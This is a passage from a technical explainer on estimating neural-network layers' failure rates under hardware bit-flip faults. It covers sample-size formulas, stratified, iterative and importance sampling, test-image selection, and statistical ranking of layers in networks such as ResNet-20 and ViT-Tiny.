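|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 268,346 | 2,203,584 | 5,526,346 |
| Faults | 17,174,144 | 141,029,376 | 176,843,072 |
| Images per fault | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hardware | graphics processor | graphics processor | desktop CPU |
| Time | about 37 days | about 54 days | about 56 years (estimated) |

A complete campaign of stuck-at faults in stored weights includes every single-bit flip, even though stuck-at faults are permanent and so are not soft errors. Each bit has two possible stuck-at faults, so ResNet-20 has 268,346 × 32 × 2 of them. One of the two holds the bit at its existing value and changes nothing, while the other has the same effect as a flip. The failure rate for flips is therefore exactly twice the stuck-at rate. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues,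 reports stuck-at rates of 1.16% for ResNet-20 and 1.11% for MobileNetV2, which correspond to about 2.3% and 2.2% for soft errors in the weights.

The number of faults alone doesn't reliably predict how long a campaign will take. MobileNetV2 had eight times as many faults as ResNet-20, but its campaign lasted only about one and a half times as long. ViT-Tiny has only a quarter more faults than MobileNetV2 and uses a tenth as many images per fault, yet its campaign would take decades by estimate.

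Much of that gap probably comes from the hardware and software. Bhaduri and colleagues based the 56 years on 10 seconds per injection, measured on a desktop CPU with a program that reloaded all the weights after every trial. They later changed the program to restore only the damaged table of weights and keep the images in memory. With those changes and only 128 images, a trial on their larger network, ViT-Small, took 1.9 seconds. At that speed, testing all 694.5 million of its weight bits would take about 42 years, less than the estimate for the smaller network.

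Using fewer images is safer for some failure criteria than for others. Bhaduri and colleagues argue that 128 are enough because most failures are total collapses, which any sample of images will show. A researcher who counts every changed prediction as a failure would miss many failures with only 128 images.

Leaving out harmless bits also shortens a campaign. In ViT-Tiny, the top exponent bit causes about 96% of failures. Flipping only that bit in every weight would take about 1.75 years on one machine at the original speed, or a few weeks on 30.

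### What complete campaigns are good for

A complete campaign on a small network gives researchers exact results for testing shortcuts. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues used theirs to compare four ways of sampling faults, and the later paper from the same group tested a new sampling method on the same two networks. Once a file records the outcome of every fault, a researcher can test a sampling plan by drawing entries from the file as many times as needed, without injecting more faults.

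Bires and colleagues tested all 9,437,184 activation faults in ResNet8, a small network, on 5,000 images. They used the results to check 15 repeated runs of their sampling method and 88 combinations of its settings. For the larger transformers, they could compare their method only with another sampling method, which would not reveal any bias the two methods shared.

The exact answer also holds only for the conditions of the campaign. The 1.16% rate for ResNet-20 applies to 32-bit weights, one stuck-at fault at a time, and those 10,000 images. It excludes faults in activations and arithmetic, and a rate measured on a network with 268,346 weights may not hold for one with hundreds of millions.

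Researchers can also test part of a network completely. To check a faster method of analysis, Ahmadilivani and colleagues flipped every weight bit in a randomly chosen 15% of the channels (groups of weights that each produce one output map) in six networks.

An engineer can also test small layers exhaustively. Five of ResNet-20's 20 layers contain 69% of its possible weight faults, while the first layer has only 27,648. The failure rate given earlier for ViT-Tiny's final normalization layer is an estimate from a sample, but the layer has only 12,288 bits. Even at 10 seconds per flip, testing every bit would take about 34 hours and would give the exact rate for those test images.

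## Estimating each layer's failure rate by sampling faults

For larger layers, researchers estimate the failure rate from a random sample of faults. The number of faults they need depends on how precise the estimate has to be.

### The sample-size formula

Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, worked out that number for soft errors in integrated circuits. Researchers were already injecting random subsets of faults, but their articles did not quantify how far readers could trust the results. The formula is

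n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p))),

where

- n is the number of faults to inject,
- N is the fault population, the number of possible faults,
- e is the margin of error, written as a fraction (0.01 for one percentage point),
- t depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%, 2.58 for 99%),
- p is the failure rate, which nobody knows in advance.

If a share p of all faults cause failures, the share in a random sample of n faults varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Drawing without repeats from a finite population shrinks this by a factor of √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which reaches zero when the sample includes every fault. The margin of error is t of these standard deviations:

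e = t × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

Solving for n gives the formula. Researchers usually set p to 0.5, because p(1 − p) is largest there. The sample is then big enough whatever the true rate is, though often much bigger than necessary.

ResNet-20's first layer has N = 27,648 possible stuck-at faults. With a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence, t²p(1 − p) is 1.6641 and e²(N − 1) is 2.7647, so the sample size is 27,648 / (1 + 2.7647/1.6641) = 10,389 faults.

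For large layers, the number of possible faults, N, hardly changes how many injections are needed. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) sampled faults in a small digit-reading network at 95% confidence with a 1-point margin of error. A layer with 153,600 possible faults needed 9,039 injections, and one with 205 million needed 9,604. The upper limit is t²p(1 − p)/e², which is 9,604 at 95% confidence and 16,641 at 99%. The margin, e, has a much larger effect than N, since cutting it from 1 point to 0.1 raises the limit a hundredfold, to 1,664,100 at 99% confidence.

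Sampling saves little for small layers. For soft errors alone, ResNet-20's first layer has 13,824 possible bit flips, and the formula requires sampling 7,551 of them, more than half.

### Why one sample of the whole network cannot rank its layers

For all 17 million stuck-at faults in ResNet-20, the formula gives a sample of only 16,625 injections. But random sampling distributes these across layers in proportion to layer size. The first layer has 0.16% of the faults, so it receives about 27 injections, while each of the five largest layers receives 2,284. If the first layer's true failure rate were 2%, 58% of samples would contain no failure in that layer. The rest would contain at least one failure in 27, giving an estimate of 3.7% or more.

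Ruospo and colleagues (2023) object to this use of the formula on other grounds. The formula assumes a fixed number of independent injections, each with two possible outcomes and the same chance of failure. Faults in a neural network violate the last assumption because their chance of causing a failure depends on the layer and the bit. They compare this to a seat-belt check. A random sample of drivers shows what share of all drivers go without a belt, but that share may differ between drivers under 20 and drivers in their fifties.

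They acknowledge that the objection doesn't affect the estimate for the whole network. Even in a mixed population, the probability that a randomly drawn fault causes a failure is the average over the population. The mistake is to apply the overall estimate's margin of error to each layer.

A network-wide sample shows roughly which layers cause the network's failures. At ResNet-20's stuck-at failure rate of 1.16%, the sample would contain about 193 failures, spread over the layers in proportion to the number each layer causes. These counts are useful for large layers but give almost no information about small layers that could be protected with little overhead.

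### Dividing the faults into groups

The remedy is to apply the formula separately to each group of faults whose rate the engineer wants to know. Ruospo and colleagues compared four schemes, each with a planned margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, and checked them against their complete campaigns. The error in the table is the average margin over all layers, in percentage points.

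| Scheme | Injections in ResNet-20's first layer | Injections in ResNet-20 | Error | Injections in MobileNetV2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample for the whole network | 27 | 16,625 | 1.57 | 16,639 | 3.28 |
| One sample per layer | 10,389 | 307,650 | 0.19 | 838,988 | 0.01 |
| One sample per bit position in each layer | 26,272 | 4,885,760 | 0.06 | 14,894,400 | 0.001 |
| The same, with prior guesses of p | 2,732 | 207,837 | 0.08 | 778,951 | 0.008 |

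Only the single network-wide sample missed the target margin of one point. The others had margins well below one point because the true failure rates are far below the assumed 50%. If the first layer's true rate were 2%, for example, 10,389 injections into it would give a margin of about 0.3 points.

The error margins reported for MobileNetV2 look too small. With one sample per layer, an average layer gets about 15,500 injections. At a failure rate near the network's 1.11%, the formula gives a margin of about 0.2 percentage points, roughly 20 times the reported 0.01. The ResNet-20 figures agree with the formula, so they are safer to rely on.

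Sampling every bit position separately requires many fault injections because it creates 640 groups in ResNet-20, many of them small. In the first layer, each bit position has 864 possible faults, and the formula gives a sample size of 821, or 95% of them. Over the whole network, the scheme requires injecting 28% of all possible faults.

Guessing p for each bit position in advance cuts the number of injections by a factor of more than 20. The method calculates how far flipping the bit in that position would move each weight, then averages the result over all the weights. It rescales these averages so that the smallest becomes p = 0 and the largest becomes p = 0.5. A few bits with extreme averages also get 0.5. Flips in the low mantissa bits barely change a weight, so those bits need very few injections.

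The guesses require no fault injection, but they ignore what later layers do with the error. A guess that is too close to zero makes the sample too small, so an engineer should recalculate the margin from the measured failure rates afterwards. The engineer should average the rates of a layer's 32 bit positions to get the layer's rate. Dividing all failures by all injections would overstate it, because the sample contains a disproportionate number of faults in dangerous bits.

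### Sampling in rounds

Another way to avoid assuming p = 0.5 is to estimate p during sampling. In 2025, Ruospo and colleagues published a method that starts with a small sample and uses the result to plan the next one. Their example estimates the failure rate of ResNet-20 as a whole to within one percentage point at 99% confidence.

1. They begin with p = 0.5 and a loose margin of five points, and inject 670 faults. (The formula gives 666.)
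2. The measured failure rate is 1.32%, with a margin of 1.14 points, which is still too wide.
3. They put 1.32% into the formula as p, which gives a total of 876 faults, and inject the 206 that are missing.
4. The combined estimate is 1.28% with a margin of 0.98 points, so they stop.

The true rate is 1.16%, well within the margin. Over ten repetitions, the method needed 980 injections on average, while the conventional calculation would have required 16,625.

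When the target is much tighter than the first margin, the method approaches it in steps. If P is the failure rate measured so far and E the current margin, the next margin is

e_next = e_goal + 4 × (E/3 − e_goal) × P × (1 − P),

or simply e_goal once E/3 is no larger than that. For rates near 0 or 1, the method moves almost directly to the target. For rates near 0.5, it only cuts the margin to a third, since a direct jump would need a huge sample.

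An older iterative method, first tried on the LEON3 processor, halves the margin in every round. In one run on ResNet-20 with a target margin of 0.1 points, halving took four rounds and 84,731 injections, while the newer rule took two rounds and 72,506. Fewer rounds also mean stopping the campaign less often to combine the results and restart. Most of the saving comes from iterating at all, since the one-step calculation requires 1,517,100 injections.

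### How much iteration saves per layer

Estimating each layer's failure rate to within one percentage point took an average of 15,416 injections for ResNet-20, or about 770 per layer, and 41,891 for MobileNetV2. Ruospo and colleagues report savings of 94.98% and 99.71% over one-step sampling, but the two percentages have different baselines.

| | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative method, per layer | 15,416 | 41,891 |
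| One-step baseline in the 2025 paper | 307,650 (per layer) | 14,894,400 (per bit and layer) |
| Reported saving | 94.98% | 99.71% |
| One-step count per layer | 307,650 | 838,988 |
| Saving against that count | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The MobileNetV2 baseline for a margin of 0.1 points seems to have the same problem. A layer never needs more than 1,664,100 injections at that margin, so 54 layers need at most 90 million, but the paper lists 117 million.

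Ruospo and colleagues report that iteration needs about 92% fewer injections in ResNet-20 than the scheme with prior guesses, but that scheme provides much more information because it estimates a rate for each bit position in each layer. When Bires and colleagues used both methods to estimate a rate for every bit position in every layer of ResNet8's activations, iteration needed more injections, 979,021 against 740,354.

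The size of the first round explains much of this. With p = 0.5 and a margin of five points, most groups need several hundred injections, even for harmless bits. For ResNet-20's 640 groups of weight faults, the first round would take about 387,000 injections, nearly twice the total for the scheme with prior guesses. So iteration suits an engineer who wants one rate per layer, but one who also wants a rate for each bit position would do better with prior guesses.

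Iteration also saves few injections when the layer is small and the margin very tight. At a margin of 0.01 points, both approaches had to inject more than 99% of the 55,296 faults in one MobileNetV2 layer. In a layer with 26 million faults and a similar failure rate, iteration needed 24% and the one-step calculation 86%.

The stopping rule can end a campaign too early when failures are rare. If the first sample contains no failures, the measured rate and the calculated margin are both zero, so the campaign stops. For a target margin of 0.1 percentage points, the method starts with a margin of three points, which requires about 1,850 injections. A layer with a true failure rate of 0.2% would show no failures in about 2.5% of such samples. The method would then report a rate of zero, an error of 0.2 points. At 99% confidence, errors larger than the target should occur in no more than 1% of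 campaigns. An interval that does not shrink to zero when a sample contains no failures, such as the exact binomial interval, would avoid the problem.

### Grouping faults by the value they damage

The effect of flipping a given bit depends on the number it belongs to, as in the earlier FP32 examples. Bires and colleagues use this in TreeFI to choose their samples. For each layer and bit position, they divide the range of values into intervals where a flip has a similar effect. They find these intervals with a regression tree, an algorithm that places cuts where the effect changes sharply. This step only requires counting how often each value occurs when the network runs normally, without injecting any faults.

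Each interval then gets a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on how far a flip moves the values in it. The number of injections in an interval is proportional to

W × √(r × (1 − r)),

where W is the share of the layer's values that fall in the interval. Common intervals therefore get more injections, and so do intervals with an uncertain outcome. Where nearly every flip should be harmless, or nearly every flip disastrous, a few injections are enough. The layer's failure rate for that bit is the average of the interval rates, weighted by W.

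On ResNet8's activations, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. The scheme with prior guesses took more than seven hours, and the iterative method took more than nine and a half. TreeFI was also closer to the exact results in the most fragile layers. Across five networks, it needed 45 times fewer activation injections on average than the scheme with prior guesses. That scheme was designed for weights, though, and on weights TreeFI needed 11 times fewer injections on average.

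Overconfident risk scores are the main danger, because an interval with r close to 0 or 1 gets very few injections. Of the 88 combinations of settings tested on ResNet8, 28 missed the one-point target for at least one layer and bit position. Every combination with a gentle enough risk-score curve met the target for all layers and bit positions.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws some faults more often than others and weights the results to correct for this. A fault that is ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be under uniform sampling gets a tenth of the weight.

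Suppose that in some layer 60% of flips in the top exponent bit cause failures and flips in the other 31 bits cause none. The layer's failure rate is then 60%/32, or 1.875%. A thousand uniformly drawn flips would estimate this with a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. If half of the thousand flips are instead in the top exponent bit, about 30% of the sample will cause failures. Each failure gets a weight of 1/16, because top-bit flips are 16 times as common in the sample as in the layer, and 30%/16 is again 1.875%. The standard error falls to 0.09 points, which uniform sampling would need about 22 times as many flips to match.

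*Thales* applies this idea to faults in an accelerator's flip-flops. Its target is the network's expected accuracy after one fault:

RA = Σ p(j) × A(j),

where p(j) is the probability that the fault strikes site j and A(j) is the accuracy that results. Uniform sampling copes badly because the probabilities vary so much. In YOLOv3, an object detector, a weight in the first convolution layer is about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth, since weights in slow layers stay in the hardware longer. After several thousand uniform samples, the estimated accuracies of the three larger networks were still above 100%.

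Sampling each fault j with probability proportional to p(j) × A(j) would give the exact answer from a single sample, but this requires already knowing the answer, so *Thales* uses approximations. One version treats A(j) as constant and samples according to p(j). Another keeps p(j) but assumes an accuracy loss of 15% for the top exponent bit, 8% for the next four bits and none for the rest. This version converged fastest on the five networks tested, even though the assumed losses were crude. A poor guess slows convergence but does not bias the estimate, as long as every fault that matters can still be sampled.

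Only part of this helps in estimating the failure rate of a single layer. In the *Thales* model, all weights in a layer are equally likely to be hit, so sampling them by p(j) is no better than sampling them uniformly. The gain has to come from sampling dangerous bits more often, as in the example above.

Some methods deliberately oversample dangerous faults without correcting for it. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) uses gradients, which measure how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each number, to pick the weights, activations and bits most likely to matter. About 59% of the first hundred or so faults chosen this way caused serious errors, up to 15 times the share for random faults. Most of the advantage came from choosing the right bits. On ResNet18, picking weights and activations by importance helped little when the bits were chosen at random.

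That 59% measures how well the search works and doesn't directly measure how often random soft errors cause failures. A search like this is useful for finding examples of critical faults, for instance to test a protection scheme. A ranking of layers by the faults it found would partly reflect where the gradients directed the search.

### Using fewer test images

The complete campaigns ran 10,000 test images for every injection, so cutting the number of images can save as much time as cutting the number of faults. Ruospo and colleagues used 37 images for their digit-reading network. At 47 milliseconds per image, the 37,684 injections in its four layers would take about 18 hours with 37 images and more than 200 days with 10,000.

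The margin of error in such a campaign covers the choice of faults but not the choice of images. The same team tested an object detector, Tiny YOLO, on seven images. Faults in the first layer did noticeably more harm on one of them, which showed several horses, than on the others. A different set of seven images might have given that layer a different score, however many faults the team had injected.

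The best way to choose the images depends on what the engineer wants to measure. In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) looked for critical faults, those that change the prediction for at least one test image. They ranked images by how far the undamaged network's output probabilities were from the correct answer and selected images from the middle of the range, which lie close to the boundary between classes. On ResNet18, 211 such images exposed 822 of the 826 critical faults found with all 10,000 images, while random sets of the same size exposed about 496. The method worked less well on MobileNetV2, where 14% of the images exposed 1,122 of 1,614 critical faults.

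Hard images are the wrong choice for estimating how often faults change a prediction, because their predictions change more easily than those of typical images. Bellarmino and colleagues found that hard images overstated the share of changed predictions, whereas random subsets of images estimated it without bias. In ResNet18, 5.0% of the injected faults changed at least one prediction, and 2.5% of all predictions changed. Results reported as one of these rates cannot be compared directly with results reported as the other.

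When estimating the share of predictions that faults change, testing each fault on a few random images can be nearly as good as testing it on thousands. Suppose that 2.5% of predictions change, and that every harmful fault reduces a ten-class network to guessing and so changes 90% of its predictions. The variance of each fault's result is then 0.025 × 0.975, or 0.0244, with one random image, and 0.9 × 0.025 − 0.025², or 0.0219, with all 10,000. Using all the images reduces the number of faults needed by only about 10% but takes 10,000 times as many inferences per fault.

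In practice, testing each fault on perhaps a hundred random images makes more sense than testing it on one, because changing and restoring the weights also takes time. Drawing new images for each fault keeps one unusual image from affecting the whole campaign. The calculation doesn't apply if engineers define a failure as a small drop in accuracy, because they need enough images to measure that drop.

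### Screening the layers first

Another option is to test every layer roughly, then study only the sensitive ones in detail. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for neural processing units (NPUs), a kind of accelerator, in *NPU-Aware Fault Injection and Statistical Sensitivity Analysis for CNN Reliability Evaluation*. They flipped bits in 1% of the weights of one layer at a time in an 8-bit version of ResNet-50. They first tested each layer on 100 random images and kept the layers where accuracy fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. They then tested those layers on all 3,925 images.

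This cut the total time by 60.8%. The average accuracy loss over the ten listed layers was 1.55% on the small set and 1.61% on the full one, and Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the shortcut is accurate. The scores for individual layers agree much less well. By the largest relative drop in accuracy, the top two layers swapped places:

| Layer of ResNet-50 | Score on 100 images | Score on all 3,925 |
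|---|---|---|
| Shortcut layer in the last stage | 22.18% | 16.18% |
| A convolution in the last stage | 14.68% | 25.32% |
| First convolution of the network | 4.98% | 5.39% |
| Shortcut layer in the second stage | 3.34% | 0.20% |

The second-stage shortcut layer fell from sixth place to last among the ten. An engineer who could protect only one layer would have picked the wrong one from the screening scores, but not from the full tests.

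The greater risk in screening is that it permanently excludes a fragile layer. Hua and colleagues list scores only for the layers they found highly sensitive, so their results do not show how often this happens. Their low threshold makes it less likely, since one changed prediction in 100 images lowers accuracy by a point, ten times the threshold. A low threshold also keeps more layers for the second stage, which limits the time saved.

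## Telling a real ranking from sampling noise

The top two layers of the 8-bit ResNet-50 swapped places between the small test and the full one because each score had its own error. A ranking depends on the differences between scores, and a difference is harder to measure than either score because it includes the errors of both.

Suppose an engineer injects n random faults into each of two layers with true failure rates p₁ and p₂. The two estimates have variances p₁(1 − p₁)/n and p₂(1 − p₂)/n. The samples are independent, so the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

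√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

When two layers have similar rates, the standard error of the difference between them is 1.41 times the standard error of one rate, so measuring the difference to a given margin takes twice as many injections per layer as measuring one rate to that margin. The margin also has to be smaller than the gap between the layers' rates, which is often tiny.

A margin of one percentage point is too wide for most rankings. Ruospo and colleagues give exact stuck-at failure rates of 1.36% for the first layer of MobileNetV2 and 1.27% for the last. With a one-point margin, estimates could fall between 0.36% and 2.36% for the first layer and between 0.27% and 2.27% for the last, so their order would be close to random.

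Layers are harder to rank when failures are rarer. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* compares a complete injection campaign with samples planned for margins of error of 5, 1 and 0.3 percentage points. Critical errors made up about 0.12% of outcomes. At 95% confidence, a 5-point margin requires 384 injections, which would produce fewer than one critical error on average. A 1-point margin requires about 9,500 injections and would produce about 11 critical errors, too few to compare several layers. The 0.3-point sample would produce about 120.

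### The sample size for a difference

A difference stands out from chance when it exceeds z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting the gap equal to z standard errors and solving for n gives the number of injections per layer:

n ≈ z² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Halving the gap between two layers roughly quadruples the number of injections each one needs. The two MobileNetV2 layers would need about 123,000 each. But the first layer has only 55,296 possible faults, so an engineer can test them all, which leaves no sampling error there. About 59,500 injections into the last layer would then be enough to rank the two.

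With this many injections, if the true gap equals the one in the formula, the measured gap will fall short of significance about half the time. Detecting the gap in 80% of campaigns takes about twice as many injections, and detecting it in 90% takes about 2.7 times as many.

### Four stages of sampling in a vision transformer

A May 2026 study of vision transformers by Bhaduri and colleagues shows how this affects a real ranking. They tested ViT-Tiny in four stages, each more detailed than the last.

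| Stage | Groups sampled | Injections | Planned margin | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | all weights together | 16,538 | 1 point at 99% confidence | 46.6 |
| Layer | 15 groups, including the 12 transformer blocks | about 280 per group | 2 points at 95% | 7.7 |
| Component | 25 parts of the final normalization layer and blocks 2 to 5 | 116 to 164 per part | 3 points at 95% | 8.7 |
| Bit | 32 bit positions | about 2,050 in all | 3 points at 95% for bit 30 | 4 |

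In the first stage they assumed a failure rate of 50% and measured 2.93%. They then assumed about 3% for the layers, and attribute the drop in sample size per layer from roughly 16,500 to 280 to this change. The new assumption alone would have cut it only to about 1,900. The rest of the reduction came from accepting a wider margin of error and a lower confidence level, which makes the ranking less certain.

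The bit stage produced the clearest result. Flips in bit 30, the top exponent bit, caused failures in 449 of 514 trials (87.35%). Flips in the other seven exponent bits caused 8 failures in 1,421 trials, and flips in the mantissa and sign bits caused none in 120.

Bit 30 accounts for 98% of the failures in that stage, but this overstates its share under random soft errors, because a quarter of the injections went to it. With all 32 positions weighted equally, the overall failure rate is (87.35 + 7 × 0.56)/32, or 2.85%, close to the 2.93% from the first stage, and bit 30's share of failures is the 96% mentioned earlier.

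The larger ViT-Small had nearly the same results. Its overall failure rate was 3.18%, and flips in bit 30 caused failures in 87.73% of 888 trials. Flips in the mantissa bits caused no failures in 4,600 trials, which is much stronger evidence than the 115 trials for ViT-Tiny.

Bhaduri and colleagues describe a steady rise in failure rate from bit 23 to bit 29 in ViT-Small, but bit 26 had the highest rate of the seven, at 3.13% (11 failures in 351 trials). Bits 27 to 29 had rates of 1.71% to 2.28% (6 to 8 failures in 351 trials each). Chance could easily explain the order of these four bits.

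### Which differences between layers are real

The published layer rates correspond to the following failure counts.

| Rank | Layer | Failures | Injections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final normalization layer | 18 | 162 | 11.11% |
| 2 | Block 4 | 12 | 280 | 4.29% |
| 3 | Block 2 | 11 | 280 | 3.93% |
| 4 | Block 5 | 11 | 280 | 3.93% |
| 5 | Block 3 | 10 | 280 | 3.57% |
| 13 | Block 1 | 6 | 280 | 2.14% |
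| 14 | Block 0 | 5 | 280 | 1.79% |
| 15 | Block 6 | 5 | 280 | 1.79% |

Blocks 4 and 2 differ by one failure. If all twelve blocks had a true failure rate of 3%, each would have 8.4 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The lowest of the twelve counts would average about 4 and the highest about 13. The observed counts range from 5 to 12, so they vary no more than counts from identical blocks would. The four highest counts total 44, and the expected total for identical blocks is about 45.

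Bhaduri and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences in rank, but consider the gap between the middle blocks and the rest more stable. The counts alone do not support the claim about the gap. The positions give it some support, since the top four blocks are consecutive (2 to 5), which would happen about once in 55 draws if four blocks were picked at random from twelve. The middle of the network may therefore be somewhat more fragile, but the order within it is unknown.

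The final normalization layer does stand out. It failed in 18 of 162 injections, and a layer with a 3% failure rate would produce 18 or more failures less than once in 100,000 campaigns. But the published interval for the normalization layer, 7.43% to 14.80%, is too narrow. The margin of error shrinks as the sample covers more of the population, and Bhaduri and colleagues counted the population as the layer's 384 parameters. The layer has 12,288 bits that could flip, so the sample covered about 1% of the possible faults, not 42%. Correcting this widens the interval to about 6.3% to 15.9%.

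This interval now overlaps the one for block 4, which reaches 6.66%. Two layers can still differ significantly when their intervals overlap, because intervals of equal width separate only when the gap exceeds two margins, while a gap of 1.41 margins is already significant. Here the gap is 6.8 points with a standard error of 2.75, or about 2.5 standard errors.

The formula shows how unequal these two comparisons are:

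- The normalization layer against block 4 needs about 116 injections per layer to break even.
- Block 4 against block 2 needs about 23,700 per layer, if the measured rates are exactly right. At the speed of the layer stage, this one comparison would take about 87 hours.

Determining which of blocks 4 and 2 ranks higher would hardly be worth the time. The two blocks are the same size, and if the measured rates were exact, protecting the wrong one would reduce the benefit by 0.36 points out of 4.29, or about 8%.

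The component stage partly rechecks the layer ranking. It measured the final normalization layer again and found 10 failures in 116 injections (8.62%), a lower rate than its first measurement. Top-ranked layers often drop when remeasured, because a layer is more likely to rank first if chance inflated its estimate. One normalization layer in block 2 had 8 failures in 116 injections, which is too close to the final layer's result to tell which is more vulnerable. Block 2 also supplied four of the seven highest-scoring components, while block 4, the top block in the layer stage, had only one in the top ten.

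More injections would not correct the bias that comes from picking a table of weights first and then a weight within it. Eight of the twelve tables in each block are short lists of biases and normalization parameters, which together hold 0.6% of the block's weights. If the layer stage used the same procedure, about two thirds of its injections landed in those lists, and the resulting rate would describe them better than the block as a whole.

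### Comparing layers on one bit

Because bit 30 dominates, flipping only that bit should separate layers with far fewer injections. Suppose that flips in bit 30 cause failures 95% of the time in one layer and 80% in another, and that flips in other bits never do. The layers' overall failure rates are then 2.97% and 2.50%. With uniform sampling over all 32 bits, the formula requires about 9,300 injections per layer to separate them. If every injection hits bit 30, it requires 36 per layer.

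Testing only bit 30 is unreliable for layers where other bits also cause failures. A layer's failure rate is the average of the rates for its 32 bit positions, so bit 30 can contribute at most 1/32, or 3.1%. The final normalization layer's rate of 11.11% implies failures from at least four bit positions. A test of bit 30 alone would miss most of those failures. Blocks 2 to 5 are also above 3.1%, so either other bits do more harm there or the estimates are too high. An engineer could use bit 30 to compare the blocks and test a smaller sample of the other exponent bits to look for exceptions.

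Layers can also be easier to rank by the number of failures they cause than by failure rate, because the number of bits in each layer is known exactly and only the rate has sampling error. One of ResNet-20's largest layers has 85 times as many possible faults as its first layer, so the first layer would need a failure rate 85 times as high to cause as many failures. Rough estimates of the two rates will usually be enough to rank these layers.

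### Many comparisons at once

Fifteen layers form 105 pairs, so testing each pair at 95% confidence would flag about five as different even if all the layers had the same failure rate. The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the allowed 5% error by the number of comparisons. For 105 pairs, it raises z from 1.96 to 3.49, which multiplies the injections needed by 3.2.

An engineer who wants to protect only three of the 15 layers needs fewer comparisons, because the order within the chosen three and within the other twelve does not matter. That leaves 3 × 12 = 36 pairs, which gives a z of 3.2 and requires 2.7 times as many injections as a single comparison.

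The normalization layer's lead of 2.5 standard errors over block 4 would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Even comparing the layer only with the 14 other groups requires a lead of 2.9. Its excess over the typical rate of 3% is still significant after correction. These results are consistent because block 4 had the highest count of twelve similar blocks, so its rate is probably an overestimate.

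The same problem affects studies that divide one large sample among many layers. Chai and colleagues injected 5,000 faults into GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, so each layer received about 140 on average. At a true failure rate of 5%, a layer would show about seven failures, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and two or three of the 36 layers could easily show twelve or more by chance. The weak layers scattered through GPT-2 Large may therefore be noise. The failure rate of close to 30% in the first layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model is harder to explain as noise.

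### Repeating the campaign

An engineer can check a ranking by repeating the whole campaign with a different random seed, the number that determines which faults the program draws. If blocks 4 and 2 really had the rates measured for them, a new campaign of the same size would put block 4 ahead only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Another check, the bootstrap, needs no new injections. It redraws each layer's recorded results at random with replacement, ranks the layers again and repeats this thousands of times.

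Ranking layers by their average accuracy loss requires knowing how much the loss varies between trials. In the ranking by Debnath and colleagues, the top two layers of MobileNetV2 differed by only 2.01 points. If the loss had a standard deviation of 10 points across trials, each 50-trial average would have a standard error of 1.4 points and the difference between two averages would have one of 2.0. The gap would then be about one standard error, too small to rank the two layers reliably.

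Repeating a sampled fault-injection campaign with new seeds reveals noise but not bias. Bires and colleagues compared results from 15 seeds with a complete campaign, which can reveal both. On a vision transformer too large for a complete campaign, their estimated rates for each layer differed somewhat from those of an older sampling method. New seeds would not have removed this difference, but the older method's estimates matched theirs once they reweighted its results by how often each range of values occurs.

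Two common measures summarize how well two rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (N(N² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a layer's two ranks and N is the number of layers. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Top-k overlap is the share of layers that appear in both top-k sets.

Rank correlation can be misleading when the aim is to choose a few layers. Suppose two rankings of 15 layers agree on the top three but list the other twelve in opposite orders. The correlation is −0.02, yet an engineer protecting three layers would choose the same three from either ranking. If the only difference is that the third and fourth layers are swapped, the correlation is 0.996, but one of the three protected layers changes.

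Top-k overlap is more useful in practice, but it has two weaknesses. Two random choices of three layers from 15 already overlap by 20% on average, and a swap between two nearly equally vulnerable layers counts as a full error. Comparing the total failure rates of the two chosen sets avoids the second problem, because such a swap hardly changes the total.

### Scores that settle sooner

*HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) used a related comparison for feature maps, the outputs of individual filters in a convolution layer. It sorted the maps by vulnerability, added up their shares of the network's total one map at a time to form a curve, and measured the average distance between the curves for different rankings. A distance near zero means that two rankings capture almost the same vulnerability at every cut-off, even if many maps have changed places.

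Mahmoud and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no result of each injection with a continuous score, the average absolute change in cross-entropy loss. The loss depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct class, so it can change even when the prediction doesn't, and every run carries some information. For ResNet50, the ranking from 256 injections per map was within 0.002 of the ranking from 2,048. They put the saving at about ten times, although going from 2,048 to 256 is an eightfold reduction.

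The loss-based ranking settles quickly, but it is right only if it agrees with the ranking based on actual misclassifications. The two rankings moved closer together as the number of injections grew, but they differed more for VGG19, which has many values per map. Mahmoud and colleagues think this is because the misclassification ranking had not yet settled.

The gain may also be smaller for FP32 weights. The tested faults replaced a value with one from its normal range or flipped a bit in an 8-bit integer, so the errors were bounded. In FP32, a flip in the top exponent bit can produce an enormous or undefined loss, and a few such results could dominate a layer's average. Engineers would need to cap the loss before using it for these weights.

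### Spending injections where the choice is close

Injecting the same number of faults into every layer wastes some of them. Once an engineer knows that a layer is robust, or that it certainly belongs in the top-k set, further injections there cannot change the choice, so the useful injections are those in layers near the top-k boundary.

Finding the most vulnerable layers is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines, called arms, with unknown average payouts and has to find the few that pay the most in a limited number of plays. In a fault campaign, each layer is an arm, each injection is a play, and a failure counts as a payout of 1.

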